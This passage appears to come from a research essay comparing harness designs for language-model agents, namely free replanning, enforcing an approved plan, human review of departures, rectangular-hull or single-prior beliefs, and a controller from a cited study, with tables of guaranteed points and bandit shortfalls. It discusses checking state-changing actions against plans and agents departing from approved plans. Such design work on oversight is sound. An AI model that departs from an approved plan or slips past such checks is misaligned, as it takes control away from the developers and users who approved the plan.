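Liu and colleagues sort tools into those that look something up, those that verify something and those that change something. In their benchmark, 176 of the 541 tools change something. A harness could let an agent replan freely while it only reads, and check each action that would change something against the approved plan just before the agent takes it.

The reviewer also needs to see the original plan and what the other branch would have yielded. A reviewer who sees only the present situation will compare 44 per cent with 43 and, if they also judge by the worst case, agree with the agent. In the 24 incidents, the reviewer would face 14 to 18 requests. If the answer is always to follow the plan, enforcing it from the start takes less effort.

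### Costs of the design options

The table gives the points each design is guaranteed over 24 copies of either problem, under the original priors. These figures are calculated from the urn, not measured on real agents.

| Design | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Departures from the plan in problem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replans with full Bayesian updating | 8 | 14 | 14 to 18 |
| Plan enforced for foreseen results | 8 | 16 | none |
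| Replans, but a reviewer holds it to the plan | 8 | 16 | 14 to 18 proposed, none carried out |
| Plans with the rectangular hull | 8 | 14 | none |
| Single prior, fewer than 40 red balls expected | 8 | 14 | none |
| Single prior, more than 40 red balls expected | 6 | 16 | none |

**Enforcing the plan** gives the best guarantee by definition, because the plan was the best one in advance. But it can fail when the plan is wrong or incomplete. Oota and colleagues note that an agent can carry out a plan faithfully and still fail because the plan suits the task poorly. The planning mode that worked best varied across their benchmarks and models, but for every combination of the two, letting the model choose the mode did worse than always using the single mode that worked best for that combination. This is a reason for the developer, rather than the agent, to decide when the agent must follow its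 plan.

**Reviewing departures** from the plan preserves the same guarantee and lets the agent respond to surprises, but it requires people's attention. The agent also has to write plans with branches, whereas most agents write lists of steps.

Epstein and Schneider proved that an agent with rectangular beliefs acts as it planned. In the urn example, it makes the same bets as the agent that replans, so it recovers none of the lost value. The developer does gain an accurate forecast of the agent's behaviour. This may be useful where a user approves plans, since the user would at least approve the repair that the agent then makes.

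**A single prior** also removes the reversal, and Bayesian agents are the easiest to build. But the agent makes the same bet in both problems, so it loses two guaranteed points in one of them, and it can do very badly if its prior is wrong. Aryal and colleagues measured this with two slot-machine arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm sometimes loses 1,000. Their infra-Bayesian agent treats the choice between safe and risky worlds as ambiguous, while a Bayesian agent gives the risky world a probability. The table shows the median shortfall of a Bayesian agent that always takes the option that looks best to it, compared with an agent that knows the true world.

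| Share of worlds that are risky | Bayesian agent's probability of a risky world | Shortfall, Bayesian | Shortfall, infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 0.99 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99 per cent | 0.01 | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1 per cent | 0.01 | 0.4 | 39.6 |

Guarding against the worst case helped a great deal when the prior was wrong, but when the world was mostly safe it led to about a hundred times the loss of a correct prior. The experiment measures the loss from caution rather than dynamic inconsistency, because the agent has no plan to deviate from.

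Where a task recurs often enough for its odds to be known, planning with a single model and enforcing its solution seems hard to beat. In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) treat the recurring decisions of a bounded task as one ordinary Markov decision process, solve it once, and run the solution as a controller around the language model. On a telecoms customer-service benchmark, this raised the success rate of the open model Qwen3.8-27B from 29 to 96 per cent with 93 per cent fewer model calls. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 96 per cent of the tasks alone and two more tasks with the controller, which cut the cost per task by about 98 per cent. These gains come from reusing solved decisions, so they are not evidence about ambiguity, but they show that binding an agent to a solution worked out in advance need not make it perform worse.

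Their controller returns any state it hasn't seen to the language model. The login agent's harness could likewise hold the agent to its plan for the results the plan lists and have the model replan for the rest. This would keep the 16 points in problem 2 and still let the agent react when a log file contains something nobody foresaw. Someone would have to decide in advance which results count as listed, which is the hardest part of the design when a tool returns free text.
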